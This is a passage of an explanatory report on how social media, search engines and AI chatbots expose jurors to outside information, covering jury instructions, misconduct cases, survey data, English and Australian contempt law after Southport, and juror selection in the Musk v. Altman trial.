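The 2020 federal model instruction lists seven platforms, including Twitter and Snapchat, but not TikTok or any AI tool. Its ban on searching "any other electronic resources" surely covers chatbots, but a juror who asks ChatGPT what "malice" means may feel that they are clearing up a word rather than researching the case. Jurors may also think that a rule against communicating with "anyone" applies only to people.

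The Judicial College's *Crown Court Compendium Part I* (2024), a manual for English judges in serious criminal trials, provides that the ban on internet searches may include a warning against "ChatGPT or similar". The New Mexico Supreme Court published a proposal on the subject, *Use of AI by Jurors* (2025), and received no comments on it.

California's draft civil instructions of 2026 would forbid jurors to use "online tools". The California Lawyers Association (2026) asked the drafters to add "applications", since some work offline, and to advise judges to consider whether a particular case calls for naming specific tools. This seems the right approach. A list of names goes out of date, as the absence of TikTok from the federal model shows, and jurors may assume that anything missing from the list is permitted. A general rule with a few current examples avoids both problems. The examples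 should include the AI summaries that search engines now put above their results, because a juror can read one without opening a chatbot.

The National Law Review's *A New Threat to a Fair Trial* (2026) argues that chatbots are a greater danger than ordinary searches. People know that a Wikipedia article is informal, but a chatbot asked about negligence gives a confident, lawyerly answer with citations, and that answer may describe the wrong state's law or cite invented cases. These errors are a good reason for the ban, though chatbots keep improving. The main reason is that even a perfect answer would reach the juror without either side having a chance to dispute it, and an answer on a point of law would compete with the judge's directions.

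### Jurors who looked anyway

On June 16, 2026, Judge Dean Bucci was choosing a jury in Dallas, Georgia, for the trial of Lacy Boles, who is accused of murdering her husband in 2019 and says he took his own life. The court clerk told Bucci that a prospective juror had asked ChatGPT about the case and shared its answer with others who were waiting. According to Court TV's *Murder trial postponed after juror asks ChatGPT about the case* (2026), Bucci held the person in contempt, released the whole group and rescheduled the trial for November. The same day, a Los Angeles judge declared a mistrial in a lawsuit over a dog attack at the singer Chris Brown's home, after a juror researched the case online and told other jurors about it, according to Curcio's *Judge Declares Mistrial in Chris Brown Dog-Mauling Trial After Juror Misconduct* (2026).

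Both came to light after the culprit had talked to other people. A juror who asks a chatbot at home and tells nobody is much less likely to attract attention. As of late June 2026, the National Law Review knew of no civil verdict overturned because a juror used AI, but it thought some jurors had probably done so undetected. A judge who suspects it must find out which chatbot the juror used, what the juror asked, how it replied and whether the reply affected the verdict. The account's chat history may show the first three, if the juror has not deleted it.

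The best-known Australian example also came to light by luck. In 2022 a jury was deliberating in the trial of Bruce Lehrmann, a former political staffer who denied a charge of rape. Court staff who were tidying up found that a juror had an academic paper that was not part of the evidence. The judge had told the jurors at least 17 times not to seek outside information, according to The Conversation's *Lehrmann trial aborted after juror accessed own information*. She had to discharge them. Prosecutors later dropped the charge, so the retrial never took place.

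Jurors broke the rules long before smartphones. In 1994 some British jurors tried to contact a murder victim with a ouija board, according to The Conversation's *Why was the Lehrmann trial aborted and what happens next*. But the internet made misconduct easier. An early tally in *Jury Instructions for the Modern Age* lists 28 cases in which judges had granted new trials or overturned verdicts, 21 of them since January 2009.

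Jurors who break the instruction can cause a trial to be abandoned or a conviction to be overturned. In 2014, a juror in Liverpool looked up a defendant on his phone and told the other jurors what he had found. The court abandoned the drugs trial at a cost of £80,000, and the juror received a suspended nine-month prison sentence and a £900 fine, the Law Gazette reported. In New York, a doctor named Robert Neulander won a new trial on a murder charge because a juror had sent many texts during the trial and tried to hide them. The state's highest court wrote of her "disregard, deception and dissembling", according to the ABA Journal's *Doc convicted of murder gets new trial because of juror's texts*.

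Judges sometimes ask too little when they hear of misconduct. In *State v. Byrd*, a New Jersey murder case, somebody alleged that a juror had done outside research, texted one of the defendants and announced an intention to convict. Appellate Law NJ's *Murder Trial Judge Inadequately Addressed Juror Misconduct* (2025) explains that the state's Supreme Court sent the case back because the trial judge's questions had not adequately addressed the allegations. In the Boston case ten years earlier, O'Toole had failed to question two jurors about their posts.

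### How often jurors break the rule

In 2011 the Federal Judicial Center, the federal courts' research agency, surveyed trial judges about jurors' use of social media. Of the 508 who responded, 30 (about 6%) had detected a juror using it during a trial or deliberations (*Jurors' Use of Social Media During Trials and Deliberations*). In a follow-up survey, 33 of 494 judges had detected it in the previous two years (Dunn 2014, *Jurors' and Attorneys' Use of Social Media*). The figures include only cases that judges detected, and many judges admitted that jurors are hard to police.

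Amy St. Eve, then a federal trial judge in Chicago, and the lawyer Michael Zuckerman surveyed 140 people who had served on juries and reported the results in 2012. Six said they had been tempted to communicate about the case on social media but had resisted. By 2014 the survey had grown to 583 jurors in federal and state courts, with similar results, and many said they had stayed silent because of the judge's instruction. In a small pilot survey that the National Center for State Courts ran at about the same time, many jurors said they would have liked to look up the case, the people involved or legal terms, which a chatbot can now explain in seconds.

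For *Are Juries Fair?* (2010), Cheryl Thomas of University College London surveyed 668 jurors from 62 cases in England. Of these jurors, 5% in ordinary cases and 12% in high-profile cases admitted looking for information about their case on the internet.

These percentages imply a good deal of misconduct, because each jury has twelve members. If 5% of jurors search and are spread randomly among juries, about 46% of juries include at least one of them, and at 12%, about 78% do. Thomas's survey concerned searching in England and the American judges were asked about social media, so the results are not directly comparable. But the difference between them is so large that judges probably discover only a small part of what jurors do.

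The true figures may be higher, since Thomas was asking people to admit to something the judge had forbidden. In England, researching a case while serving on a jury has been a specific criminal offence since 2015, which gives jurors another reason not to admit it. All these surveys predate chatbots, which half of Americans had used by 2026, according to the National Law Review.

Some jurors break the rules because they do not understand them. In a later survey by Thomas, nearly a quarter were unsure what they could do on the internet. English judges must now give every juror a written notice of the rules as well as reading them aloud. According to the Compendium, Thomas's 2020 research shows that instructions at the start of the trial reduce the risk of misconduct. In its 2020 report on jurors and social media, the Tasmania Law Reform Institute in Australia concluded that courts cannot completely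 police jurors' internet use. It recommended better information and clearer directions so that jurors would police themselves.

The case for the first demand is therefore fairly good. Most jurors report that they obey it, and a clearer instruction may help when they do not. Nobody has tested this by randomly assigning different wordings to real juries and comparing what the jurors looked up.

### Telling jurors to forget

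Courts generally presume that jurors can disregard information when a judge tells them to. The US Supreme Court called this an "almost invariable assumption of the law" in *Richardson v. Marsh* (1987). But it had already made an exception in *Bruton v. United States* (1968), in which two men were tried together and one had confessed and implicated the other. The judge told the jury to use the confession only against the man who had made it, but the Supreme Court held that the risk of jurors failing to do so was too great. A confession that a juror has seen in a feed is just as hard to put aside.

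Experiments support the exception better than the presumption. In a 1959 report on research at the University of Chicago, Dale Broeder described mock juries that heard a lawsuit over a car accident. When the driver said he had no insurance, they awarded an average of $33,000. When he said he was insured, the average was $37,000. When he said so and the judge told jurors to disregard it, the average rose to $46,000. The judge's instruction seems to have drawn attention to the insurance.

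This backfire is not typical, but jurors often fail to disregard evidence when told to. In 2006, Steblay and three colleagues pooled 48 studies with 8,474 participants. Evidence that the judge had ruled inadmissible still influenced verdicts, and telling jurors to ignore it did not necessarily remove the effect. Jurors complied more when the judge explained why the evidence was inadmissible.

The reason a judge gives for an instruction affects whether jurors follow it. In a 1997 experiment by Kassin and Sommers, mock jurors learned of a secretly recorded confession. They largely ignored it when the judge excluded it because the recording was barely audible, but it still made them more likely to convict when the judge excluded it because the police had obtained it illegally. Apparently they were willing to disregard evidence that might be wrong, but not evidence they believed to be true. A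 juror who wants to reach the correct verdict may well think it conscientious to use such evidence.

The instructions judges read today contain both kinds of reason. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CALCRIM No. 101. Cautionary Admonitions* (2025), the state's standard wording for criminal trials, judges explain that outside information may be unreliable and that the parties will have had no chance to respond to it. The English guidance adds that people who post opinions have not heard the evidence. If Kassin and Sommers are right, the warning about unreliability will be the main reason jurors disregard rumours and AI-generated images, but it will do little to make them disregard a genuine confession that the judge has excluded, because they have no reason to doubt it.

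Making jurors suspicious of a source may also help them disregard what it says. Fein, McCloskey and Tomlinson found in 1997 that mock jurors could not disregard hostile publicity just because a judge told them to, but it influenced them much less if they had reason to suspect the motives of its source. The federal warning about fake accounts and foreign governments might have the same effect, though the committee wrote it for another purpose. However, as with warnings about deepfakes, suspicious jurors may also doubt genuine recordings.

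The most direct test of the instruction against publicity is the experiment by Kramer, Kerr and Carroll, in which a judge's direction to disregard news reports did not reduce the effect of either factual or emotional publicity. In Thomas's survey, a fifth of the jurors in high-profile cases who remembered media reports said they found it difficult to put the reports out of their minds. Presumably others were influenced without noticing.

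### The juror who searches for nothing

Thomas's most useful result for this problem, which attracted less attention in 2010, is that 26% of jurors in high-profile cases said they had seen information about their case on the internet, while only 12% said they had looked for it. In ordinary cases the figures were 13% and 5%. Thomas suggested that some of those who said they had seen it had searched for it and did not want to admit it. But many had probably just come across it, even before recommender systems filled most people's feeds with posts from strangers.

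The first demand does not help these jurors, because they have not looked for anything. Judges can only tell them what to do once they have seen something. The federal model requires them to ignore it and, in some circumstances, report it. The Ninth Circuit's *Consideration of Evidence*, an instruction for federal courts in the western states, requires them to "turn away and report it". But by the time jurors recognise that a clip concerns the case, they have often seen the important part, particularly if it is a thumbnail with a fake quotation like those about the Combs trial. Judges must then rely on the second demand, which the experiments suggest people often cannot meet.

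The duty to report would also become impractical if jurors took it literally. If each of 18 jurors and alternates sees one clip about the trial every two days, as in the earlier example of someone who watches 100 short videos a day, the judge can expect nine reports a day. In practice most jurors would soon stop mentioning the clips, so the judge's daily question would bring out remembered newspaper headlines but few of the clips.

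Platforms rank videos partly by watch time, so a juror who scrolls past a clip at once should get fewer like it, and one who watches to the end should get more. The drafters of the instruction to turn away may not have had this advantage in mind, but judges could explain it to jurors in one sentence.

### Muting, logging off and sequestration

Several platforms let users block posts that contain chosen words. A court could give jurors a list with the names of the defendant, the victim and the town, and show them how to enter it. This would take a few minutes and cause no hardship. The filter would miss videos whose captions do not contain the words, and the many posts that use a nickname, a misspelling or only a picture. The list should contain only names jurors have already heard in court, or it could reveal something new about the case.

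In 2022 the Mozilla Foundation, a nonprofit that campaigns for a healthier internet, tested similar controls on YouTube. It used data from more than 22,000 volunteers to measure how well YouTube's buttons for rejecting a video work. "Not interested" prevented only about 11% of similar recommendations. Telling YouTube not to recommend the channel worked best, preventing 43%. Word filters operate differently and may do better, but a judge should not assume that a juror who has set one up will see nothing about the case.

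Logging off is more reliable. In an experiment by the economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues, published in 2020, researchers paid American Facebook users $102 to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. Most complied, and they ended up knowing less about the news than a comparison group, as a court would want. But the participants had all said they would accept $102 or less, so the experiment does not show how the keenest users would respond to an unpaid order. Jurors also use social media to run businesses and keep in touch with their families, and enforcing a compulsory break would mean inspecting their phones. A voluntary break, with a small addition to the jury fee, might be worth trying in a trial of a week or two.

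Courts already restrict jurors' devices during the day. In a report published by the U.S. Courts, a committee of judges and lawyers in the western states recommended limiting seated jurors' use of devices at the trial judge's discretion. Some judges collect phones at the courtroom door. This prevents jurors from asking a chatbot for help in the jury room, where it would probably do the most damage, but they can still use their phones on evenings and weekends.

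Sequestration is the only safeguard that also covers jurors' evenings, and it is hard on them. In the 1995 murder trial of O.J. Simpson, the jurors lived in a hotel for about nine months. The judge dismissed ten of them for various reasons, and others once refused to come to court to protest the removal of deputies who guarded them. Sequestration costs much less in a shorter trial. In George Zimmerman's 2013 trial in Florida, it cost about $33,000 for 22 nights, or $1,500 a night.

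The hotel bill is perhaps a smaller problem than sequestration's effects on the jury. People who care for children or elderly relatives, or whose employers will not pay them, are more likely to ask the judge to excuse them, so the jury may be less representative. Jurors desperate to go home may also give in sooner. There is little good evidence about either effect, or about how far sequestration changes verdicts, because judges reserve it for unusual cases and do not assign it at random. Sequestration also cannot undo the effect of clips that jurors saw in the months before they were selected.

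In Chauvin's trial, Judge Cahill compromised by planning to sequester the jurors only once closing arguments began. On April 11, 2021, with the evidence almost over, a police officer shot and killed Daunte Wright, a Black motorist, in a Minneapolis suburb, and protests followed. Chauvin's lawyer asked Cahill to sequester the jurors immediately and to question them about what they had seen. Cahill refused both requests. The jurors went home to their phones for another week, then spent one night in a hotel before reaching a verdict.

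## Contempt of court in England and Australia: restraining what is published

Questioning jurors, warning them or moving the trial leaves prejudicial posts and articles online. English and Australian courts can also fine or imprison the publisher for contempt by publication. These countries need such a law more because their judges rarely let lawyers question potential jurors about their opinions.

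### Why American judges cannot restrain the press

In October 1975 police in Sutherland, a Nebraska town of about 850 people, arrested a man for killing six members of one family. Judge Hugh Stuart forbade journalists to report the man's confessions until the court had chosen a jury. The US Supreme Court struck down the order in *Nebraska Press Association v. Stuart* (1976). Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that a judge must first consider how much publicity there will be, whether milder measures such as those in *Sheppard* would be enough, and whether the order would work. Stuart had not shown that the milder measures would fail. Burger also doubted that the order would do much good, because a Nebraska court would struggle to control publishers elsewhere and rumours in a small town "could well be more damaging than reasonably accurate news accounts".

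English courts mostly punish publishers after publication instead of stopping them in advance, but American judges can rarely do either. Since *Bridges v. California* (1941), they have needed proof of a clear and present danger to justice before punishing a publisher, and ordinary hostile coverage does not meet that test. They can still gag lawyers and sometimes the parties. Burger's practical doubts also apply to contempt law, and the problem of rumours became a national controversy in England in 2024.

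### The English test

Under the Contempt of Court Act 1981, anyone who publishes to the public, whether a newspaper, a police force or a person with a phone, can be liable if the publication creates a substantial risk that the course of justice in a particular case will be "seriously impeded or prejudiced". The Law Commission, the independent body that recommends legal reforms for England and Wales, explains in its *Contempt of Court Supplementary Consultation Paper* (2025) that publishers can be liable even if they did not intend or foresee that risk. The rule applies only while proceedings are "active", which in a criminal case usually means from the time of an arrest. The maximum penalty is two years in prison. Unless a court acts on its own initiative, only the Attorney General, a government minister, can bring such a case or allow someone else to.

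The rule can apply even when the suspect never stands trial. At the end of 2010, police in Bristol arrested Christopher Jefferies, a retired teacher, over the murder of his tenant Joanna Yeates, and several newspapers vilified him. He was innocent, and a jury later convicted another man. The High Court fined the *Daily Mirror* £50,000 and *The Sun* £18,000 for contempt, although police had never charged Jefferies.

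English judges also rely on jurors to forget what they have seen, so they treat a story published many months before a trial as less risky than the same story published just before it. That reasoning is weaker now that feeds bring old stories back.

### Southport

On July 29, 2024, Axel Rudakubana, aged 17, murdered three young girls and tried to kill several other people at a dance class in Southport, in north-west England. Social media users quickly spread a false story that the attacker was a Muslim migrant. Riots broke out in the town the next day and then across the country. By the end of August police had made 1,280 arrests, and rioters had injured about 300 officers.

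Police released little about the attacker, on the advice of the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which runs most prosecutions in England and Wales. They wanted to avoid committing contempt or prejudicing the trial so badly that a judge would have to stop it permanently. In *Police response to the 2024 summer disorder* (2025), MPs on the Home Affairs Committee criticised the limits on disclosure, concluding that they had "created an information vacuum that allowed disinformation to flourish", as The Independent (2025) reported.

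The lack of information may explain less of the violence than the MPs thought. By the day after the attack, police had said that the suspect was born in Cardiff, but the false story that he was a newly arrived migrant persisted. Contempt was also not the only reason for caution, since English courts usually protect the names of defendants under 18. The Law Commission considers it an open question whether more information would have prevented or reduced the violence.

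It is also unclear how much the law stopped police from saying. The head of the CPS explained that the defence had not yet said what it would dispute, so almost any detail might have mattered at trial. But a suspect's birthplace rarely tells a jury anything about guilt, and the Law Commission accepts that an official correction may be less likely to count as contempt when false claims are already circulating. It warns, however, that a correction can itself do harm. If police answered a rumour about a suspect's religion by describing his past violence, the true information would be prejudicial too. Rudakubana pleaded guilty in January 2025, so no jury had to decide his case.

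### What the Law Commission recommends

The government asked the Law Commission to speed up its work on these questions, and the Commission published the first part of its report in November 2025. The *Summary of Contempt of Court Report (Part 1) on Liability* (2025) sets out the main proposals on publication.

| | Contempt of Court Act 1981 | Recommended rule |
|---|---|---|
| When it applies | Usually from arrest until acquittal or sentence | From charge until verdict or guilty plea |
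| Risk | Substantial risk of serious impediment or prejudice | The same |
| State of mind | None, but publishers escape liability if they prove that they took care and did not know the case was active | The accuser must prove that the publisher was aware of a risk that the case was active |
| Public interest | A defence if the risk is "merely incidental" to a wider discussion | The same defence, with clearer wording |
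| Attorney General's decisions | Courts apparently cannot review them | Courts can review them |

The move from arrest to charge would have mattered in Southport, because the first riot came before police charged Rudakubana. McNamara and Schaefer (2026) say in *Contempt of court* that it would give the authorities more flexibility to counter misinformation. But police would still have had a reason to withhold damaging facts, which can spoil a trial whether or not anybody is liable for publishing them. The change would also have made it harder to punish the newspapers that wrote about Jefferies. Their articles appeared before any charge, so under the recommended rule they would have been liable for contempt only if someone had proved that they meant to interfere with justice. Jefferies could still have sued for libel, as he did successfully.

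Jonathan Hall, the independent reviewer of Britain's terrorism laws, wanted the Act to list facts that are generally safe to publish, such as a suspect's name, age and nationality. The Law Commission agreed that these facts and a suspect's ethnicity are usually harmless, but it rejected a fixed list because the risk depends on the case. For example, a suspect's immigration status could be central to a trial for an immigration offence. Police guidance of August 2025 now recommends releasing ethnicity and nationality in some high-profile investigations. The guidance will probably help officers more than a change in the law, because they can use it on the first night of an investigation.

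The Law Commission also decided against a new defence for people who release information to protect public safety. Such a defence would be needed only when a publication had created a substantial risk of serious prejudice, and the right to a fair trial is unqualified under the European Convention on Human Rights. Media lawyers suggested exempting publications that impede justice without making the trial unfair, but a publisher could not know whether its publication qualified until the defendant revealed their case months later.

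A news site can be liable for an article it published years earlier if the article is still available when proceedings become active, according to *Changes proposed to contempt law for online publishing*, a Journalism.co.uk article. In 2013 the Law Commission proposed to exempt anything first published before that point. Parliament made it an offence for jurors to research their case, as the Law Commission had also recommended, but did not enact the exemption. The 2025 proposal would help publishers who do not know about a new case, but would do less for a national newspaper that has covered the arrest.

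The government has not yet changed the Act, so the 1981 rules still apply to every post about an arrest. In October 2025 the justice minister Sarah Sackman told Parliament only that the government would consider the recommendations (Parallel Parliament, *Contempt of Court*, 2025). The Attorney General's Office had opposed letting courts review its contempt decisions, according to Holbrook's *Should Decisions of the Attorney General be Judicially Reviewable?* (2025). A draft bill is due with the second part of the report in spring 2027, according to the Law Commission's project page, *Contempt of court*.

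### Hinch, Glennon and Dupas

Australia's main cases began with Michael Glennon, a priest awaiting trial in the 1980s for sexual offences against children. Derryn Hinch, a Melbourne radio presenter, told listeners that Glennon already had a criminal record. Hinch argued that the public needed to know because Glennon still had contact with young people. In *Hinch v Attorney-General (Vic)* (1987), the High Court of Australia upheld Hinch's punishment for contempt. The test was whether the broadcasts had a "real and definite tendency" to prejudice the trial. This excludes remote or speculative risks but, like the English test, does not require proof that any juror was listening. The public safety argument that the Law Commission rejected after Southport had therefore already failed in Australia, in a case where the danger was more plausible.

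Glennon then argued that the publicity had made a fair trial impossible and asked for a permanent stay, an order that ends a prosecution for good. He had an unusually good case because a court had found that Hinch's broadcasts tended to prejudice his trial. The High Court refused the stay in *Glennon v The Queen* (1992). It held that a stay was justified only if no directions to the jury or other measures could realistically make the trial fair. The justices preferred to rely on careful directions, questions to jurors and the removal of individual jurors where necessary. They also warned against using stays to discipline the media indirectly.

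The two decisions can be reconciled because they answered different questions. In *Hinch* the High Court asked whether a broadcast was likely to cause harm, and in *Glennon* whether the trial could still be fair after the damage was done. Similarly, a driver can be guilty of dangerous driving even if no accident results. But if directions to the jury work as well as the justices said in *Glennon*, it is hard to see why Hinch's broadcasts were dangerous enough to punish.

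*Dupas v The Queen* (2010) took this trust in directions furthest. When Peter Dupas stood trial for a third murder, he had already been convicted of two and had been the subject of sensational reports for years. The High Court held that jurors need not be ignorant of a defendant and that Dupas had to show that no combination of safeguards could make his trial fair. There is a strong reason for this demanding rule, since without it the most notorious criminals would be the hardest to try. However, the rule leaves no room for a modest remedy when directions probably help but do not fully work. Laghai counts *DPP v Patterson*, a 2025 ruling by the Supreme Court of Victoria, among more recent decisions in this line. Trial courts must follow the High Court's rule, so only the High Court or parliament could change it.

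### Trial by judge alone

Most Australian states let a judge try a serious case without a jury, and a Queensland court may consider heavy pretrial publicity when deciding whether to allow this. Chris Dawson was tried this way in New South Wales after *The Teacher's Pet*, a podcast that accused him of murdering his wife in 1982, attracted tens of millions of downloads. A court first postponed his trial to let the publicity fade, then allowed a trial without a jury, and the judge convicted him in 2022.

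In England, a judge can already sit without a jury if there is a serious danger of jury tampering. The Law Commission mentioned extending this to cases of extremely prejudicial publicity, as something the public might have to accept in return for more disclosure, but made no formal proposal. In March 2026 it said that the government's separate plans to curtail jury trials gave it no reason to revise its contempt recommendations (Crosby, 2026, *Juryless Trials Won't Alter Law Commission Contempt Rules*).

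In a judge-alone trial, the judge has to publish reasons for the verdict, so an appeal court can see which facts the judge relied on. That is an advantage over a jury, whose members may have used something from a feed without saying so. But Laghai points out that judges see the same online material as everyone else and may absorb it without noticing. Using judge-alone trials regularly would also stop ordinary people from deciding the cases the public cares about most.

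Laghai contrasts two trials over the actor Johnny Depp's dispute with his former wife, Amber Heard. A judge in London rejected his libel claim against a newspaper publisher in 2020, and a jury in Virginia largely sided with him against Heard in 2022, during intense online commentary. The contrast suggests that the publicity may have influenced the jury, but it cannot establish this because the two trials had different defendants, evidence and libel laws.

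### Laghai's three proposals

Laghai argues that judges still think of publicity as a burst of identifiable stories, although people now see fragments of a case over months from sources they cannot name. Laghai does not want Australia to abandon juries or rewrite its contempt law, but proposes three remedies.

- **Candour in court.** Judges deciding on a stay or a change of venue would examine the scale and persistence of all the publicity, online material included, instead of a few headlines. Their directions would explain how algorithms reinforce earlier interests and would warn about deepfakes and AI commentary.
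- **Narrow duties on platforms.** When a court notified a large platform of a serious pending case, the platform would have to check how its feed and search engine handled posts about it. It would have to stop promoting posts that state guilt as fact and synthetic media that purport to show the crime. A separate option would require labels on AI-generated material about an identifiable accused person.
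- **Court-supervised AI monitoring.** Software would scan news sites, public posts and search results, separate neutral reports from commentary and flag posts that treat guilt as settled. Both sides would see its reports, and the judge would make every decision. An appeal court could later consult the archived reports.

The first proposal costs little and is hard to oppose, but the experiments on warnings and directions suggest that a better explanation may not reduce bias much.

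The invented feed from the Mangione section shows how the platform duty might work. The fan's tribute scored 0.67, the accusation 0.55 and the court report 0.14. If the platform cut the accusation's score by four-fifths, to 0.11, the accusation would appear below the court report, but anyone who looked for it could still find it. The tribute would stay at the top because it does not say that anybody is guilty. Laghai's duty would protect defendants without limiting publicity that favours them. English contempt law covers prejudice to either side, and a platform duty should probably do the same.

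Laghai draws the idea of platform-design duties partly from Britain's Online Safety Act 2023, which requires large platforms to assess how their systems spread illegal or harmful material. The Act does not mention juries or contempt, and it may be a poor model for AI-generated posts. In the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Social media, misinformation and harmful algorithms* (2025), MPs called the Act "already out of date" because it did not adequately address generative AI. They renewed their calls for reform in 2026, and the government resisted, according to Lewis Silkin's *Online safety, generative AI and misinformation* (2026).

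A different weakness of the monitoring tool is that it would measure what people had posted, while a judge needs to know what jurors have seen. The media count in the Kohberger case had the same weakness. A judge in Melbourne would learn little from a report that 4,000 posts call the defendant a murderer if nobody knew how many of them had reached Melbourne. The tool would be more useful for finding a particular fake, such as an invented confession, so that the judge could ask jurors about it or correct it.

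### Free speech and the problem of finding a publisher

Online discussion of a case is often valuable, for example when people question a police account or a weak prosecution. Open justice, the principle that courts work in public so that people can scrutinise them, depends on that discussion. The English defence for discussion of public affairs gives it little protection, because the risk created by a post about the case itself is not "merely incidental". A platform's software would also have to decide whether a post states guilt as fact, and a company that feared penalties would probably hide too much. Laghai accepts that monitoring could make people afraid to talk about crime. The suggested limits are sensible. The tool would use only public material for a limited period, and would not search for jurors' names or track individual users.

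The number of posts makes the law hard to enforce, even against those that are clearly unlawful. People posted "Free Luigi" more than 47,000 times in two days, far more posts than any Attorney General could prosecute. Many posters are anonymous, and others live abroad. In 2018, to protect a second trial, a Melbourne judge banned reports of Cardinal George Pell's conviction for child sexual abuse, which the High Court later quashed. Foreign news sites reported it anyway, and some Australian outlets reported only that a jury had convicted a prominent person they could not name. In 2021 the Supreme Court of Victoria fined Australian media companies about A$1.1 million in total for breaching the order, but it could not punish the foreign sites.

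Algorithmic ranking also raises the question of who published a post. Suppose a man with 200 followers calls a defendant a murderer. His post creates almost no risk to a trial until a recommender system shows it to two million people. He wrote the post, but the platform gave it that audience. The Law Commission's requirement that the publisher be aware of a risk that proceedings were active would be hard to apply to a platform until somebody told it about the case, which is a good argument for Laghai's system of court notices.

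Australian defamation cases suggest that courts could rule either way on whether a platform publishes the posts its feed shows. In 2021 the High Court held that media companies were publishers of readers' comments on their Facebook pages. A year later it held that Google was not the publisher of a newspaper article to which its search results linked. A feed does more than a search engine to show people posts they did not ask for, but the platform does not write its users' posts.

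Contempt law is harder still to apply to a chatbot's answer. No editor at the company approved it, and the user who asked may be the only person to read it. English law covers communications addressed to the public or a section of it, so a single private answer might not count. But if the chatbot gives a thousand people similar false accounts of a defendant's record, it may affect a jury pool as much as a newspaper article would, even though there is no single publication for a court to identify.

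### Whether contempt law keeps material from jurors

Nobody appears to have compared jurors' exposure with and without contempt law. The Law Commission found little data even on how often courts find people in contempt or what penalties they impose. The case for the law therefore rests mostly on indirect evidence.

The mock jury experiments give the best reason to think contempt law could help. Since a judge's direction does little to undo the effect of hostile articles, preventing publication should work better than asking jurors to forget what they read. Large publishers also have lawyers, assets and reputations to protect, so the threat of a fine probably stops some of them from printing a defendant's record. Police were cautious about what they said after Southport, which shows that contempt law affects official sources too.

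But jurors in countries with contempt laws still see a good deal of information about their cases. In Thomas's survey, conducted while the 1981 Act was in force, a quarter of English jurors in high-profile cases said they had seen information about their case online. Many jurors in a 2001 New South Wales study also recalled media coverage. Laghai cites a survey by Burd and Horan (2012), in which Australian judges and lawyers reported that jurors searched for information and also came across it by chance in their feeds. These findings don't show that the law fails, since jurors might have seen more, or worse, without it.

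If Parliament adopts the Law Commission's later starting point, researchers could measure the effect by comparing how often news sites and popular posts mention a suspect's criminal record between arrest and charge, before and after the change. They could also ask local people what they remember. A sharp rise on news sites but not in posts by ordinary users would suggest that the old rule had restrained professional publishers and hardly anyone else.

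## Musk v. Altman: a party that owns the platform

Contempt law is aimed mostly at outsiders who publish material about somebody else's case. In a federal case in Oakland, California, in the spring of 2026, the most vocal publisher was the plaintiff, Elon Musk, who was posting on his own platform, X, which he had bought as Twitter in 2022 and renamed. He was suing OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, along with its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman.

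Musk, Altman and Brockman helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015. Musk gave it about $38 million, left its board in 2018 and sued in 2024. He claimed that Altman and Brockman had betrayed the charity by building a for-profit company on top of it, and that Microsoft, which he also sued, had helped them. He wanted the defendants to pay up to $150 billion to OpenAI's charitable arm, and Altman and Brockman to be removed. OpenAI replied that Musk had supported the change and was trying to damage a competitor of his own AI company, xAI.

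The jury was only advisory. Federal judges can use an advisory jury for claims that carry no right to a jury trial, but they must still make their own findings. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers was therefore free to reject the verdict, though she had told the lawyers she would probably follow it.

### Choosing jurors who dislike one side

*Pretrial Order No. 1* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, provided for nine jurors and no alternates. Potential jurors from seven counties around San Francisco Bay answered a questionnaire before they came to court. Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Case Will Test Jury Process for Rich and Famous* (2026) reported that the final version of the questionnaire was still not on the public docket three days before jury selection. That leaves open whether it asked what people had learned about the dispute, as the defence in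 the Boston bombing case had wanted, or only how they felt about the parties.

On April 27 the judge and the lawyers questioned 40 prospective jurors over five hours. Some had called Musk "greedy, racist and homophobic" and a "world-class jerk" in their questionnaires, Courthouse News' *Jury selection commences in Musk-Altman feud* reported. Much of the anger was about his work for the Trump administration's Department of Government Efficiency. Altman drew weaker reactions, and several people told the court that his name sounded familiar but they had no strong opinion of him, according to the German broadcaster DW.

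One prospective juror said he could not put aside his feelings about Musk, and Gonzalez Rogers removed him for cause. Musk's lead lawyer, Steven Molo, challenged three others, but she kept them all. "The reality is that people don't like him," she said, adding that many people disliked Altman too. Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Jurors ‘Rose Up to the Plate,’ Judge Seats Nine* (2026) quotes her as saying that everyone she had questioned "rose up to the plate". She then let each side strike five people without giving a reason, one more than she had planned. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that Molo used all five and OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, used four, while Bloomberg Law reports that both sides used five.

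The judge relied on the jurors' promises, and the research described in the Boston section suggests that such promises are a poor guide to bias. Her decision still had some merit, because the jurors disliked Musk for his politics, which had nothing to do with whether OpenAI had broken a promise. Molo made that point in his questions. He asked one man who worried about governments using AI whether he would be open to hearing that Musk shared the worry. Musk testified on three days, and the greater danger was that jurors who thought him a bad person would not believe him.

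### The Twitter investors' trial

Judge Charles Breyer, of the same federal district, had faced the same problem in San Francisco in February. Twitter investors had sued Musk, accusing him of driving down the share price in 2022 by publicly wavering over whether to buy the company. Breyer told the lawyers that he could search the entire country without finding people who had no views on Musk, whom he compared to a president. He said the question was whether they could set those views aside. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Twitter Trial Gets Jurors Who Can Set Aside Feelings* (2026) reports that he asked those who could not to raise their hands, and removed nearly 40 people.

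| | Twitter investors' trial | *Musk v. Altman* |
|---|---|---|
| Musk's role | Defendant | Plaintiff |
| Potential jurors questioned | 93 | 40 |
| Removed after saying they could not set their views aside | Nearly 40 | 1 |
| Jurors seated | 9 | 9 |
| Verdict | Against Musk | Against Musk, advisory |

The gap between the two removal figures is probably weak evidence of a difference between the two communities, which overlap. Bloomberg Law had expected about 100 people in Oakland, and Gonzalez Rogers had sent out the questionnaires partly to filter out those with the strongest views. If the questionnaires did that, the most hostile people would have gone before anyone could count them. A show of hands also gives people who would rather not serve for three weeks an easy way to be excused.

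Breyer did not always accept a prospective juror's promise to be fair. He removed a man who said he could be impartial but had written that he disagreed with the existence of billionaires, and a woman who hated how Musk had fired Twitter's content moderators. The woman's complaint concerned the takeover at issue in the trial, which is a better reason for removal than general dislike. The man's answer is harder to distinguish from those Gonzalez Rogers tolerated two months later. Musk's lawyer Stephen Broome objected that the court had heard so much hatred of his client that "we're becoming desensitized". He said that in any other case, a juror who wrote that they hated the defendant would be removed immediately. His objection has merit, because a judge who compares each candidate with the rest of a hostile pool may seat people whom nobody would accept in an ordinary trial.

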